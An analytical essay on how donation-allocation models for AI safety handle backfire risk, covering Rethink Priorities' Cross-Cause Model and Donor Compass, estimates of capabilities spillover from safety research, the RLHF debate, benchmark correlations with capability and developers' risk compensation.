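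One user who ran the megaproject on its defaults got an average of 154 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 21 for a charity that just meets GiveWell's standard and 719 for chicken welfare campaigns. Backfire has little effect on this ranking. The megaproject would score about 177 without it and about 101 if the harm were as large as the benefit. The harm would have to be about twice the benefit for the project to fall to GiveWell's standard, and it would then be close to doing net harm. These averages are rough because more than 99.6% of the draws showed no effect, so the whole result came from fewer than 600 draws. Some of the tool's risk-averse weightings gave the megaproject a negative score, as low as −56.

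### Objections to the defaults

Most complaints about the AI defaults concerned how little the money seemed to achieve. One user calculated that the megaproject would lower existential risk by about 0.6% over the next century and thought $8 billion should achieve more. Another pointed out that the first user had ignored backfire and mistaken 2.7%, the chance of any effect, for the chance of success. If the 0.6% was calculated from 2.7%, correcting both mistakes lowers it to about 0.37%. The confusion is understandable, because people rarely need to distinguish having an effect from succeeding until someone asks about harm.

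The team member who defended the low figure argued that money alone may not solve the problem. Alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, may be too hard to solve with any amount of money, or easy enough that the extra money isn't needed. Even if it is somewhere in between, persuading developers to adopt the solution could be very hard politically. This is a reasonable case for a high q, but the team member conceded that both q and s might be lower for such a large project. If q falls to 90% and s to 60%, and harm is 0.3 times the benefit, the expected reduction nearly triples, to 0.048b. If harm is twice the benefit, the default inputs give a gain of 0.0027b and the revised inputs give a loss of 0.02b. The size of the harm, which is the input with the weakest support, therefore determines whether the concession makes the megaproject look better or worse.

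Another user noticed that the megaproject was more likely to do nothing than the tool's small AI project, although both had the same split between good and bad effects. This user expected the opposite, since a bigger project should be more likely both to succeed and to backfire. The team agreed and said it would probably revise some template projects. Users also found the same 70% in the defaults for a portfolio of biosecurity projects and for a project on the safety of nanotechnology. Separate estimates for three such different fields would be unlikely to match exactly, so the 70% looks like a placeholder and not a finding about AI.

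The team more or less confirmed this. It had set out to supply fairly authoritative numbers, but its members could not agree on them, and it told users to put very little trust in the defaults. A critic replied that Rethink Priorities was underestimating how many people would use the defaults anyway, including the funders it most wanted to influence. The team accepted this as fair and suggested that it might offer several sets of defaults representing different views. The critic was right to raise the problem, because a funder who doesn't know what to enter for s will leave it at 70%, and the resulting cost-effectiveness estimate for AI safety will look as if somebody had assessed the chance of backfire.

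Much of the remaining argument was about the value of the future. Users said that a thousand years was far too short for anyone who cares about the long term, and that the defaults left out vast numbers of possible digital people. These objections affect how AI safety compares with malaria nets, but not whether the megaproject helps or harms on average, provided the same future is at stake in both cases. They can affect that too if the chance of backfire is correlated with the size of the future, a possibility Rethink Priorities itself raised.

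### From projects to funds

The Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and uses a mathematical model to divide them among other charitable funds that work on global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The Donor Compass is a simplified interface to that model where anyone can enter their own values and see where the money would go. According to Rethink Priorities' *Cross Cause Fund our first distribution round*, the organisation has already given out more than $700,000 based on the model's recommendations, so how the model treats harm affects real grants.

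For each recipient fund, Rethink Priorities simulates the effects of an additional donation thousands or millions of times. In the launched version, it then reduced the results to 48 numbers, one for each combination of six time periods (from the first five years to everything beyond 500 years) and eight risk profiles. A risk profile is a rule for turning a spread of outcomes into a single number. The neutral profile uses the average, while others give extra weight to harm or less weight to extreme benefits. The model takes the six numbers for the donor's chosen profile, multiplies each by the weight the donor gives that time period, and adds up the results.

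Laura, a Rethink Priorities researcher who formerly posted as Laura Duffy, explained that the team assumes humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk of extinction drops. The structure allows for harm as well as benefit, because a project that raises or lowers the risk now changes the chance that people reach the safer future, and so loses or gains a share of that future's value. She listed the assumption of a single dangerous period as a weakness, since the risk might stay flat, or rise and fall many times.

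A donor can't enter a different chance of backfire. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* describes the estimates for each fund as fixed inputs that do not vary with the donor's outlook, so someone who thinks AI grants backfire twice as often as the team assumes can't adjust the model to match. The closest option is the "cluelessness" factor described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which is meant for people who consider any guess about the direction of long-term effects arbitrary. It runs from 0 to 1 for each time period, so it can shrink or remove the estimated effects of a period but cannot turn a benefit into a harm. The methodology also lets users multiply a fund's cost-effectiveness to reflect how AI might change its work, but a multiplier of zero or more can't make a helpful fund harmful either.

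### Why the AI fund's score changes sign

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* walks through an example using the dataset of 31 March 2026. The imaginary donor has $10 million, gives no weight to animals, and values effects more than 500 years away a tenth as much as effects today. Scores are in weighted years of human life, and the very large scores come from the generations who would never live if humanity died out.

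| Fund | Neutral | Upside Skeptical |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (Sentinel Bio) | +1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear (Longview) | +1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | +1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | +20,024 | +19,796 |
| Lead Exposure Action Fund | +18,689 | +16,994 |

The profile in the right-hand column is for donors who distrust a model's most optimistic results. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and counts everything up to the 97.5th percentile in full. Between there and the 99.9th percentile, an outcome at percentile p has the weight

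weight = e^(−(ln 100 / 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

which falls to 1% at the 99th percentile. Outcomes above the 99.9th percentile count for nothing. The model then divides by the average weight, about 0.978. The two global health funds hardly change, because their best outcomes are not much better than their typical ones. All three catastrophic-risk funds turn negative, and the AI fund's loss is about 50 times as large as either of the others.

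For example, suppose a grant has a 2% chance of doing one unit of good, a 1% chance of doing one unit of harm, and a 97% chance of doing nothing. Its average effect is 0.02 − 0.01, or +0.01. All of the good outcomes lie in the top 2%, so ignoring the top 2.5% of outcomes removes every success but leaves every backfire, and the average becomes about −0.01. The exact formula keeps 3.5% of the benefit and gives a score of −0.0095.

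Rethink Priorities explains in its walkthrough that nearly all of the catastrophic-risk funds' expected value comes from the upper tail, and that what is left without it can be negative. But it also writes that the model interprets the most likely outcome as "slightly harmful rather than hugely beneficial". The toy case contradicts this, because its score is negative even though by far the most likely outcome is that nothing happens. A score under this profile is an average over roughly the lower 98% of outcomes, so a few severe harms can make it negative even if every other outcome is zero. "Slightly" is also an odd way to describe a loss 25 times as large as the AI fund's neutral gain. A donor who took the sentence literally would conclude that Rethink Priorities expects a typical AI grant to do a little damage, which the scores don't imply.

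The sign in the toy case depends on where the cut-off falls. If the profile excluded only the top 1% of outcomes, the average would be zero, and if it excluded only the top 0.5%, the grant would look beneficial again. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would change the results.

The sign of the score also depends on whether the modeller discounts every draw or draws the outcome at random, though the ordinary average is the same either way. In the toy case, discounting every draw makes each one worth +0.01, so there is no upper tail to remove and the score stays at +0.01. Drawing the outcome at random gives a score of −0.0095. Anyone applying such a profile to a model of AI safety should first find out what a single draw represents.

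### Applying the profiles to the 2023 defaults

Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* also defines the other profiles. "Downside Critical" multiplies every harm by five. "Combined" does the same and discounts extreme benefits. A further group, based on weighted linear utility, gives larger benefits less weight and larger harms more weight. According to the guide, Rethink Priorities uses only some of these profiles in its current advice.

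The table below applies the simpler profiles to the toy grant and to the CCM's megaproject. For the megaproject, b and h are fixed amounts, and the scores are multiples of b.

| Profile | Toy grant | CCM megaproject |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.0100 | +0.0165 |
| Upside Skeptical | −0.0095 | −0.0020 |
| Downside Critical | −0.0300 | +0.0068 |
| Combined | −0.0504 | −0.0119 |

The megaproject does well in the neutral row because its backfires are mild, and it stays positive even when each backfire counts five times over. It turns negative under the upside-sceptical profile, even though that profile adds no weight to harm beyond a small rescaling. The megaproject's total chance of success is 1.89%, so all of its successes fall in the part of the distribution to which the profile gives almost no weight. The harm at which the megaproject breaks even drops from 2.33 times the benefit to about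 0.06 times. For projects that rarely succeed, this profile comes close to a rule against funding anything that could backfire.

Extreme benefits may deserve more doubt than extreme harms. People who estimate a fund's impact often want it to look good, and donors pick the funds with the highest estimates, which are more likely than average to be overestimates. But an estimate of how a safety grant might cause an extinction is at least as speculative as an estimate of how it might prevent one. In the toy case, discarding both the best and worst 2.5% of outcomes leaves an average of exactly zero, so a donor who distrusts the model's extremes in general would have no reason to think the grant either useful or harmful.

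### How much harm the published scores imply

Neither the walkthrough nor the methodology page gives the AI fund's chance of backfire, and the guide to the data viewer doesn't describe an input for it. The methodology page links to the inputs for each fund, a longer account of the methods and a log of updates, which are the best places to start looking for s. The two published scores for the AI fund still put a lower limit on how much harm the model assigns to it.

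The neutral score is the average over all outcomes. Multiplying the upside-sceptical score by 0.978 undoes its rescaling and gives the same average with most of the top 2.5% of outcomes removed. For the AI fund, the remaining outcomes contribute about −2.65 × 10³¹ to the average, so the expected harm is at least 2.65 × 10³¹. The expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by the neutral score, 1.10 × 10³⁰, so the expected harm is at least 96% of the expected benefit.

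This is far more harm than in the CCM, where the defaults make the expected harm about 13% of the expected benefit. The same calculation for the biosecurity fund gives a minimum of about 4%, although the true figure could be higher if some of its benefits fall below the cut-off. The AI fund's neutral score of +1.10 × 10³⁰ is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the expected harm rose by about 4%, or the expected benefit fell by about 4%, the score would be zero. Simulation errors also distort differences like this the most. It would be unwise to read much into the sign of the score in the March dataset without knowing how stable the score is from one set of draws to the next.

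The data viewer should allow a better calculation, since it shows each fund's value under all eight profiles. Downside Critical counts each harm five times and the neutral profile counts it once, so the two values differ by four times the expected harm. Adding a quarter of that difference to the neutral value gives the expected benefit. In the toy case, the values are +0.01 and −0.03, so the difference is 0.04 and a quarter of it is 0.01, the correct expected harm. This method can't distinguish a frequent mild harm from a rare severe one, but an outsider could use it to check whether the expected harm in the latest data is still almost as large as the expected benefit.

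### What a negative score does to the money

A fund cannot receive less than nothing, so a negative score may affect the split no more than a score of zero. This depends on how the model combines worldviews, Rethink Priorities' term for sets of moral values and attitudes to risk. In the walkthrough, a donor has 80% credence (confidence) in the upside-sceptical worldview and 20% in the neutral one. If the $10 million is divided between the worldviews in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets the sceptical worldview's $8 million and the biosecurity fund gets the neutral worldview's $2 million. The biosecurity fund would still get $2 million however harmful its grants were under the sceptical worldview.

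The alternative, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, is to average each fund's scores across worldviews and give the money to the fund with the highest average. Here the biosecurity fund gets all $10 million. Rethink Priorities explains that the neutral worldview's scores, around 10³¹, are so much larger than the sceptical worldview's, around 10⁴, that the 80% credence in the latter makes no practical difference. But 10⁴ is GiveWell's score under the sceptical worldview. The biosecurity fund's score is −5.18 × 10²⁹, and including it lowers the fund's average by almost a fifth, though that average is still easily the highest.

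The sceptical worldview makes the AI fund's average score negative, at about −2.1 × 10³¹ at these credences. A donor would need more than 96% credence in the neutral worldview for the average to be positive, compared with a little over 4% for the biosecurity fund. Averaging is often criticised for letting worldviews with enormous numbers dominate. The largest number in this dataset is a harm, although critics usually have enormous benefits in mind.

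The AI fund receives nothing in any of the walkthrough's scenarios, including the one in which a neutral donor has $100 million to give. In that scenario, the biosecurity and nuclear funds receive all the money because their neutral scores are ten times the AI fund's. Backfire is much of the reason the AI fund's score is so low. If the backfires in the March dataset did nothing instead of causing harm, the AI fund would score at least 2.8 × 10³¹, more than twice the biosecurity fund's published score. The AI fund would still score higher if the biosecurity fund's harms were removed too, unless those harms were many times larger than the minimum.

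### The model in late 2026

Rethink Priorities has since changed the model to allocate money in steps of $2 million, rather than the walkthrough's $10 million, and to combine six methods of reconciling worldviews. It has also separated two attitudes that the original eight profiles combined. A "skeptical profile" sets the level of distrust in the most extreme simulated results, and a "risk profile" sets the level of aversion to the chance of doing nothing or doing harm. This is an improvement because doubting a model's numbers and caring more about harm are different reasons to avoid a grant. The rule that discounts benefits above the 97.5th percentile remains as one of the skeptical profiles.

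The allocation used fourteen worldviews at launch. Laura explained that five of them, which together hold 30% of the credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Under those five, the catastrophic-risk funds lose their astronomical scores and are compared with other funds on the lives they save or lose in the next century. This reduces the far future's influence on the split, but backfire still counts because an extinction within the century would kill everyone alive at the time.

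It is not entirely clear how much uncertainty the simulations include. According to the methodology page, the team assigns probability distributions to all inputs when it estimates effects on extinction risk, but the FAQ describes most of the model's inputs as single numbers. These can both be true if the FAQ description refers to inputs such as moral weights. The team is still preparing a detailed sensitivity analysis, which would show how much the split depends on particular assumptions.

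The model assumes that each fund becomes less effective as it receives more money, so it multiplies the fund's score by a factor that falls from one towards zero. Rethink Priorities states as a limitation that this factor does not distinguish between projects becoming less likely to succeed and projects becoming more likely to do harm.

An invented fund with a 10% chance of doing one unit of good and a 1% chance of doing one unit of harm scores +0.09 under the neutral profile and +0.05 under Downside Critical. Suppose additional money lowers the neutral score by a third, to +0.06. If the cause is a fall in the chance of success to 7%, the Downside Critical score should be +0.02. If the cause is a rise in the chance of backfire to 4%, the score should be −0.10, and a donor who cares especially about harm should stop giving. The model reduces the Downside Critical score by a third in both cases,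 to +0.033. Multiplying a positive score by a factor between one and zero can't make it negative, so the model can't represent a fund that does good with its first $10 million and harm with its next $100 million.

Growing harm of this kind is more likely in AI policy than in most of the model's other areas. Rethink Priorities observes that several groups often try to influence policy in the same countries, so one bad intervention could damage the prospects of the rest. It believes this concern may matter most for AI grantmakers. Each additional grant then puts earlier grantees' work at risk as well as its own. In the March dataset, expected harm is already at least 96% of expected benefit, so a small rise in the chance of backfire would make further grants from the AI fund do more harm than good.

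## Estimating how far safety research speeds up AI capabilities

Rethink Priorities' published scores show how much harm its model assigns to AI grants, but not where the harm comes from. For research grants, people argue most about capabilities spillover. If a safety project helps developers build stronger systems, advanced AI arrives sooner and everyone has less time to prepare. A modeller can convert the lost time into percentage points of catastrophe risk and subtract it from the benefit:

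net effect = direct risk reduction − (days of acceleration × added risk per day)

Suppose a project's safeguards lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and each year by which advanced AI arrives earlier raises it by 2 points. Each day then adds 2 ÷ 365, or about 0.0055 points, so the project breaks even if it brings advanced AI forward by about 1.8 days. The table gives the break-even number of days for other inputs.

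| Direct risk reduction | Lost year adds 0.5 points | Lost year adds 2 points | Lost year adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | 0.7 days | 0.2 days | 0.07 days |
| 0.01 points | 7.3 days | 1.8 days | 0.7 days |
| 0.1 points | 73 days | 18 days | 7.3 days |

The number of days of acceleration has to be a mean. A project with a 90% chance of causing none and a 10% chance of causing 20 days causes two days on average. In the example, it would do slightly more harm than good on average, although it would help nine times out of ten.

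### From a project's output to a number of days

Suppose two of the project's ten published results each make training AI models 2% more efficient. Together they would bring advanced AI forward by about 5.5 days if nobody else would ever have found them. If other people would have supplied two thirds of that gain before advanced AI arrived, the speedup falls to about 1.8 days, and the project does roughly as much harm as good.

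Small changes to these guesses can change whether the project lowers or raises the risk. If only one of the ten results helps developers, the acceleration is 0.9 days and the project lowers the risk by about 0.005 points. If two help but others would have supplied only a third of the gain anyway, the acceleration is 3.7 days and the project raises the risk by about 0.01 points.

The conversion from efficiency to days is the part of this chain with the most data behind it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat a model's capability as depending on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute (the amount of computation used to train it). They take efficiency to triple each year and cite an estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold. At 4.5-fold, the product grows 13.5-fold a year. A 1% gain in efficiency is therefore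 what the field would otherwise have reached 1.4 days later:

365 × ln(1.01) ÷ ln(13.5) ≈ 1.4

The other estimates they list for leading models put efficiency growth at 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which gives 1.0 to 1.5 days. The calculation assumes that every leading developer adopts the improvement, so a technique that only one company uses would have a smaller effect. Data on training compute since 2024 are also scarce.

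A modeller who can't put a value on individual results can count research effort instead. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, which is again worth about 1.4 days of progress. The gain is small because research effort roughly triples each year in their figures, so the field would have reached the extra 1% about three days later anyway. A safety field whose spillover always equals 1% of capabilities research would bring advanced AI forward by a day or two in total, not by a day or two every year.

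AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI systems, and this feedback could make spillovers more dangerous. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, the feedback is too weak for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Each additional point would have to raise research productivity by about 15% to sustain the acceleration, and they estimate that it raises productivity by 9%. They calculated the 9% by spreading a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers over a 16-point rise in the index. They think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, but also that the productivity gain per point has been rising.

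Below the threshold, feedback increases the eventual gain from extra research but also speeds up the whole field. In their model, these two effects roughly cancel, so the head start in days barely changes, but each day carries more risk because more happens in it. A modeller who expects AI to automate much of AI research should therefore raise the added risk per day and be wary of also multiplying the number of days.

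Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues had no data on the last of these, and they note that OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Their calibration also covers only the loop in which better AI improves research, not the loop in which better products attract investment that pays for more chips. That omission matters because the best-known accusation of spillover is about investment.

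Finally, "advanced AI" may not have a single arrival date. Cunningham and colleagues think progress could speed up in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, while other abilities lag behind. A spillover that makes AI better at mathematics a week sooner may do little to hasten the abilities that would cause a catastrophe.

### What safety benchmarks have in common with capability

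The share of a safety project's output that helps capabilities is usually a guess. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) came closest to measuring it by testing whether models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They ran 12 capability benchmarks on 26 chat models and used principal component analysis to find the single score that best summarised the results, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. A higher score on any of the safety benchmarks means safer behaviour.

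| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
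| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability, so a company could present a bigger model as a safety advance. They also found it hard to predict which benchmarks do this from arguments about what a benchmark ought to measure.

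The correlations of 0.82 and 0.20 compare different models, so neither should be entered as the share of a project's output that speeds up AI. They show that stronger models do better on ETHICS, but not that research on machine ethics makes models stronger. A negative correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. Resistance to jailbreaks correlates negatively with capability, but a company may find a model much easier to sell if strangers can't get it to misbehave. An experiment could measure spillover by applying a safety technique to one model, holding everything else fixed and testing whether the model became more capable, but it would still miss the effect on sales.

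The study is more useful for checking estimates of direct risk reduction. If a project mainly raises scores on a benchmark where each new generation of models does better anyway, developers would probably have got most of the improvement without it, so the project reduces risk by less than it appears to.

Later work makes the 2024 correlations look less settled. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reanalysed the data and found that many of the benchmarks weakly correlated with capability were also barely correlated with one another, apart from three jailbreak tests. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend heavily on the metric. On R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work, the correlation with a general knowledge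 test was 0.71 when they scored accuracy on safe and unsafe records equally, but 0.16 when they counted only the safe records that models correctly judged safe. The second figure had been 0.85 for their first nine models and fell as they added more, so any correlation based on a few dozen models may be unreliable.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Results from one widely reported test of social bias were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests, which is consistent with what Ren and colleagues had found for part of that test. Since researchers don't yet agree on how to measure a safety property, a modeller should treat the share of safety work that spills over as a judgement about each project.

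### The dispute over RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the case people cite most often. Researchers developed it largely for safety reasons, and companies then used it to turn raw language models into products. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

Christiano's main critic in the comments blamed RLHF for the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that this added about $10 billion to investment in capabilities. Christiano thought the estimate was far too high until he learned that the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. The extra $10 billion was then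 an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano readily accepted.

Christiano guessed that a rise of this size would bring human-level AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks. The critic replied that the new money was aimed more directly at human-level AI than most AI spending, and might matter three to five times as much per dollar. That would raise Christiano's estimate from one to two weeks to three to ten weeks. If losing a year adds 2 points of risk, losing one week adds about 0.04 points and losing ten weeks adds about 0.38.

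These estimates are for ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. Christiano thought most of the excitement came from the chat format, the free and easy access, and the public's ignorance of how good GPT-3 already was. He believed that training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. The evidence was a comparison between two OpenAI models, one trained by imitation and its successor trained with RLHF, which showed a real but modest improvement. But another commenter pointed out that OpenAI may also have changed the underlying data between the two.

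The critic's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unviable. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF, but the claim that Microsoft had done so rested on an outsider's guess. The comparison with the older OpenAI models supports Christiano and the Bing episode supports the critic, but neither is close to a controlled experiment.

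Christiano's "wild guess" was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and perhaps shortened the time to powerful AI by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. If each lost year adds 2 points of risk, the work would need to have cut the risk by about 0.024 points to compensate, assuming a day lost then did as much harm as a day lost later. Christiano doubted that assumption, because people were doing so little to reduce AI risk in 2018 that losing a week of their work did little harm.

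Christiano also argued against a general policy of avoiding safety work that has capability benefits. Researchers have to fix the simple problems before they can study the harder ones, and if they avoided all such work, they would learn very little about how real systems fail. Several more ambitious safety proposals build on the same methods as RLHF. Holding back would also gain little time, because safety researchers are a small part of the AI field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up. He has guessed elsewhere that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about spillover, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

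His defence doesn't cover everything done in the name of safety. He was more sympathetic to the view that researchers shouldn't build larger models sooner just to study them, since they could do most of that work later, when the models exist anyway. He also didn't think improving RLHF counted as useful safety work unless it addressed a real failure.

Those who want a stricter rule reply that people can't be trusted to make this trade-off case by case. Companies have huge incentives to make models stronger, and researchers have reasons to think well of their own projects, so a norm of minimal capability benefits would be safer in practice. This is a reasonable worry about the people making the estimates, but the norm ranks projects strangely. It puts a project with one unit of safety and no spillover above one with ten units of safety and one of spillover. Subtracting the harm of spillover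 from the benefit of safety puts the second project first if a unit of spillover does less than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good.

### What others would have found anyway

Much of the RLHF dispute was about when somebody else would have discovered it. Christiano thought someone else would probably have done so. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have moved to language models after GPT-3 and done RLHF or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had persuaded him that RLHF would help companies sell AI. The critic also said that Anthropic was the only capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF process between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

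This exchange suggests that a modeller who wants to know how soon others would have found a result should look for independent groups working towards it, and shouldn't count groups that learned the idea from the project. If three unconnected teams are already close, the project probably saves them very little time. The number of people working on the idea is weak evidence of how soon an outsider would have found it if they all once shared an office.

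How much publishing a technique early speeds up AI depends on both how long others would have taken to find it and how much it speeds up the field in the meantime. If others would have found it four months later, and it makes the whole field 1.5% faster during those 120 days, publishing it now brings advanced AI forward by 1.8 days. A modeller who enters the full 120 days would make the harm nearly 70 times too large.

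The same discount applies to the benefit. One commenter told Christiano that if others would have done RLHF anyway, his work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters. That is true, but the commenter had noticed a real asymmetry in how people argue, and complained that some defenders of RLHF research had earlier argued that it might never happen without them. A defender who multiplies a project's harm by one third because of counterfactual discovery has to ask whether the same third applies to the safety gains. If it does, the net effect shrinks but keeps its sign. The discount helps the project only if other people would have produced the capability gains sooner than the safety gains. That is often plausible, because companies have more reason to look for improvements they can sell.

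Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* criticizes this whole line of reasoning, using Christiano's post as its example. The company argues that advancing capabilities does much more harm than it may appear to, even when others are likely to do similar work soon after, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify doing so. One reason to take this seriously is that many groups can reason the same way at once. If ten groups each publish an advance because one of the others would have done so next month, each may correctly count its own contribution as close to zero, yet together they move the field forward by a month. A funder who supports several of these groups should estimate the acceleration for all of them together.

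### Publishing interpretability research

People who worry about spillover from interpretability research argue that someone who understands how a model works may see how to build a better one. They point to a 2022 architecture called H3, whose designers tested their ideas on a copying task that interpretability researchers had studied. Christiano thinks the capability benefits of interpretability aren't always large but are often far from zero, especially when the work gives real insight into what models are doing.

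Defenders of interpretability research say they can't name a leading model whose accuracy improved because of it. This is stronger evidence about the past than about the future, because interpretability hasn't yet transformed safety practice either. A method that explained how models reason would probably help both safety and capabilities researchers. In a Monte Carlo model, the benefit and the spillover should therefore be correlated, so that the draws with the largest safety gains also tend to have the most acceleration. The benchmark correlations from Ren and colleagues don't cover interpretability, which they left out because it lacked established benchmarks.

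A group that has already done the research still has to decide whether to publish it, and that decision should count only the benefit and harm that publishing adds. Suppose the project reduces risk by 0.01 points if everyone can use it and by 0.004 if the group shares it privately with a few safety teams. Publishing then adds 0.006 points of benefit. At 2 points per lost year, publishing is worthwhile only if it brings advanced AI forward by less than about 1.1 days, compared with 1.8 days for the project as a whole. The group could also publish the finding without the details that would help someone train a stronger model, if the two can be separated.

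### What a lost year costs

The added risk per year of lost time has the least evidence behind it. Advanced AI will arrive only once, so nobody can compare an early arrival with a late one. Cunningham and colleagues write that sudden increases in capability would leave less time for technical and social safeguards, which gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The example's figure of 2 points is invented.

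A modeller can at least check that the value given to a lost year fits the rest of the model. If the total risk is 1%, as in Jones's baseline, a lost year can hardly be worth 2 percentage points, because an extra year would then have to remove more risk than there is. At the 9.15% median in the Analytica model, 2 points means that an extra year would remove about a fifth of the risk. It is easier to estimate directly what fraction of the risk an extra year would remove. If that fraction is a tenth and a project removes a thousandth of the risk, the break-even acceleration is 3.65 days, whatever the total risk is.

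Hazem's career calculator assumes that each doubling of all past safety research cuts the risk by 5%. If we also guess that the total doubles every three years, one more year of research cuts the risk by about 1.7%. With a total risk of 9.15%, losing a year then adds about 0.16 points, and the project in the example could cause 23 days of acceleration before it did net harm. The 0.16 points is much lower than 2 points because it counts only lost research. Governments, companies and the public would also use the time to prepare, and a modeller who thinks their preparations matter more than research should use a higher figure.

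If lost safety research were the only harm from bringing advanced AI forward, a project that supplies 0.5% of the world's safety research in a year would break even by bringing it forward 0.5% of a year, or 1.8 days. With about 2,000 people in the field, the break-even point for an average researcher would be 4.4 hours per year of work. Christiano's guess of less than 1% for a large safety field amounts to less than 3.65 days for each year of the field's research. By that standard, the field as a whole gains far more research time than it loses to spillover, although a single project with an unusually large commercial effect could still do net harm.

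This result depends on which days are lost. If the safety field grows with calendar time, bringing AI forward removes days from the end, when the field is largest. With ten times as many researchers at that point, the allowance falls from 4.4 hours to about 26 minutes. Christiano expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous. If that period lasts as long whenever it starts, early acceleration removes only early days, when little safety work would have happened. A modeller choosing between these assumptions has to decide whether safety efforts grow because time passes or because AI becomes more alarming. Interest grew after ChatGPT, which favours the second explanation, but regulation and training researchers also take time that more alarming AI wouldn't shorten much.

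Acceleration could even lower the risk. Christiano argued that if safety researchers held back RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest in a rush, making later progress faster and more abrupt. He thought that such effects "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down. If "most" means more than half, each lost year adds less than 1 percentage point of risk instead of 2, and the break-even acceleration in the example rises to more than 3.65 days. If earlier progress also alerts governments and the public in time to act, the added risk per day could be negative, which would make the spillover a benefit. Delay can also prolong other dangers. If a well-managed AI would end a 0.1% yearly chance of some other catastrophe, each year of delay adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, which a modeller who counts that catastrophe should subtract from the risk added by a lost year.

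A funder should be slow to rely on a negative value, because it would mean that almost any capabilities project counted as safety work. The argument about a later rush also assumes that people can make up for lost time by spending more. They can if they lack money or chips, but if they lack an idea that takes years to find, most of the delay remains.

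## Modelling how competing developers respond to better safety research

A safety project can raise the risk of catastrophe even if its capabilities spillover is zero. Developers who know that their systems are safer may release them sooner or build more dangerous ones. This response, called risk compensation, can cancel some or all of the safety gain, or even outweigh it. Modellers usually estimate direct risk reduction with developers' behaviour held fixed, so they have to correct the estimate for risk compensation.

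### Crossing a deployment threshold

Suppose a developer will deploy a system only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 20%. Its newest system has a 30% chance, so the developer holds it back. Safety research then cuts the chance to 15%, and the developer deploys the system. If nobody else would have deployed a similar system, the research raises the probability of catastrophe from 0 to 15%. If a less careful rival would have deployed one at 30% anyway, the research halves the probability from 30% to 15%.

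Let p be the chance that someone else would have deployed at 30%. The probability of catastrophe is 0.30p without the research and 0.15 with it, so the research breaks even when p is 50%. In general, the break-even value of p is the risk after the research divided by the risk before it. Research that cuts the risk to 3% breaks even when p is only 10%, while research that only just reaches the 20% threshold breaks even when p is 67%. Research that cuts the risk to 25% can't backfire in this way, because the careful developer still holds back.

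These figures assume that the developer judges the risk correctly. If the research makes the risk appear to be 15% when it has actually fallen only to 27%, the break-even value of p is 90%. A developer could easily make this mistake if weaker systems fail in ways that engineers can find and fix, while the catastrophic failures appear only in stronger ones.

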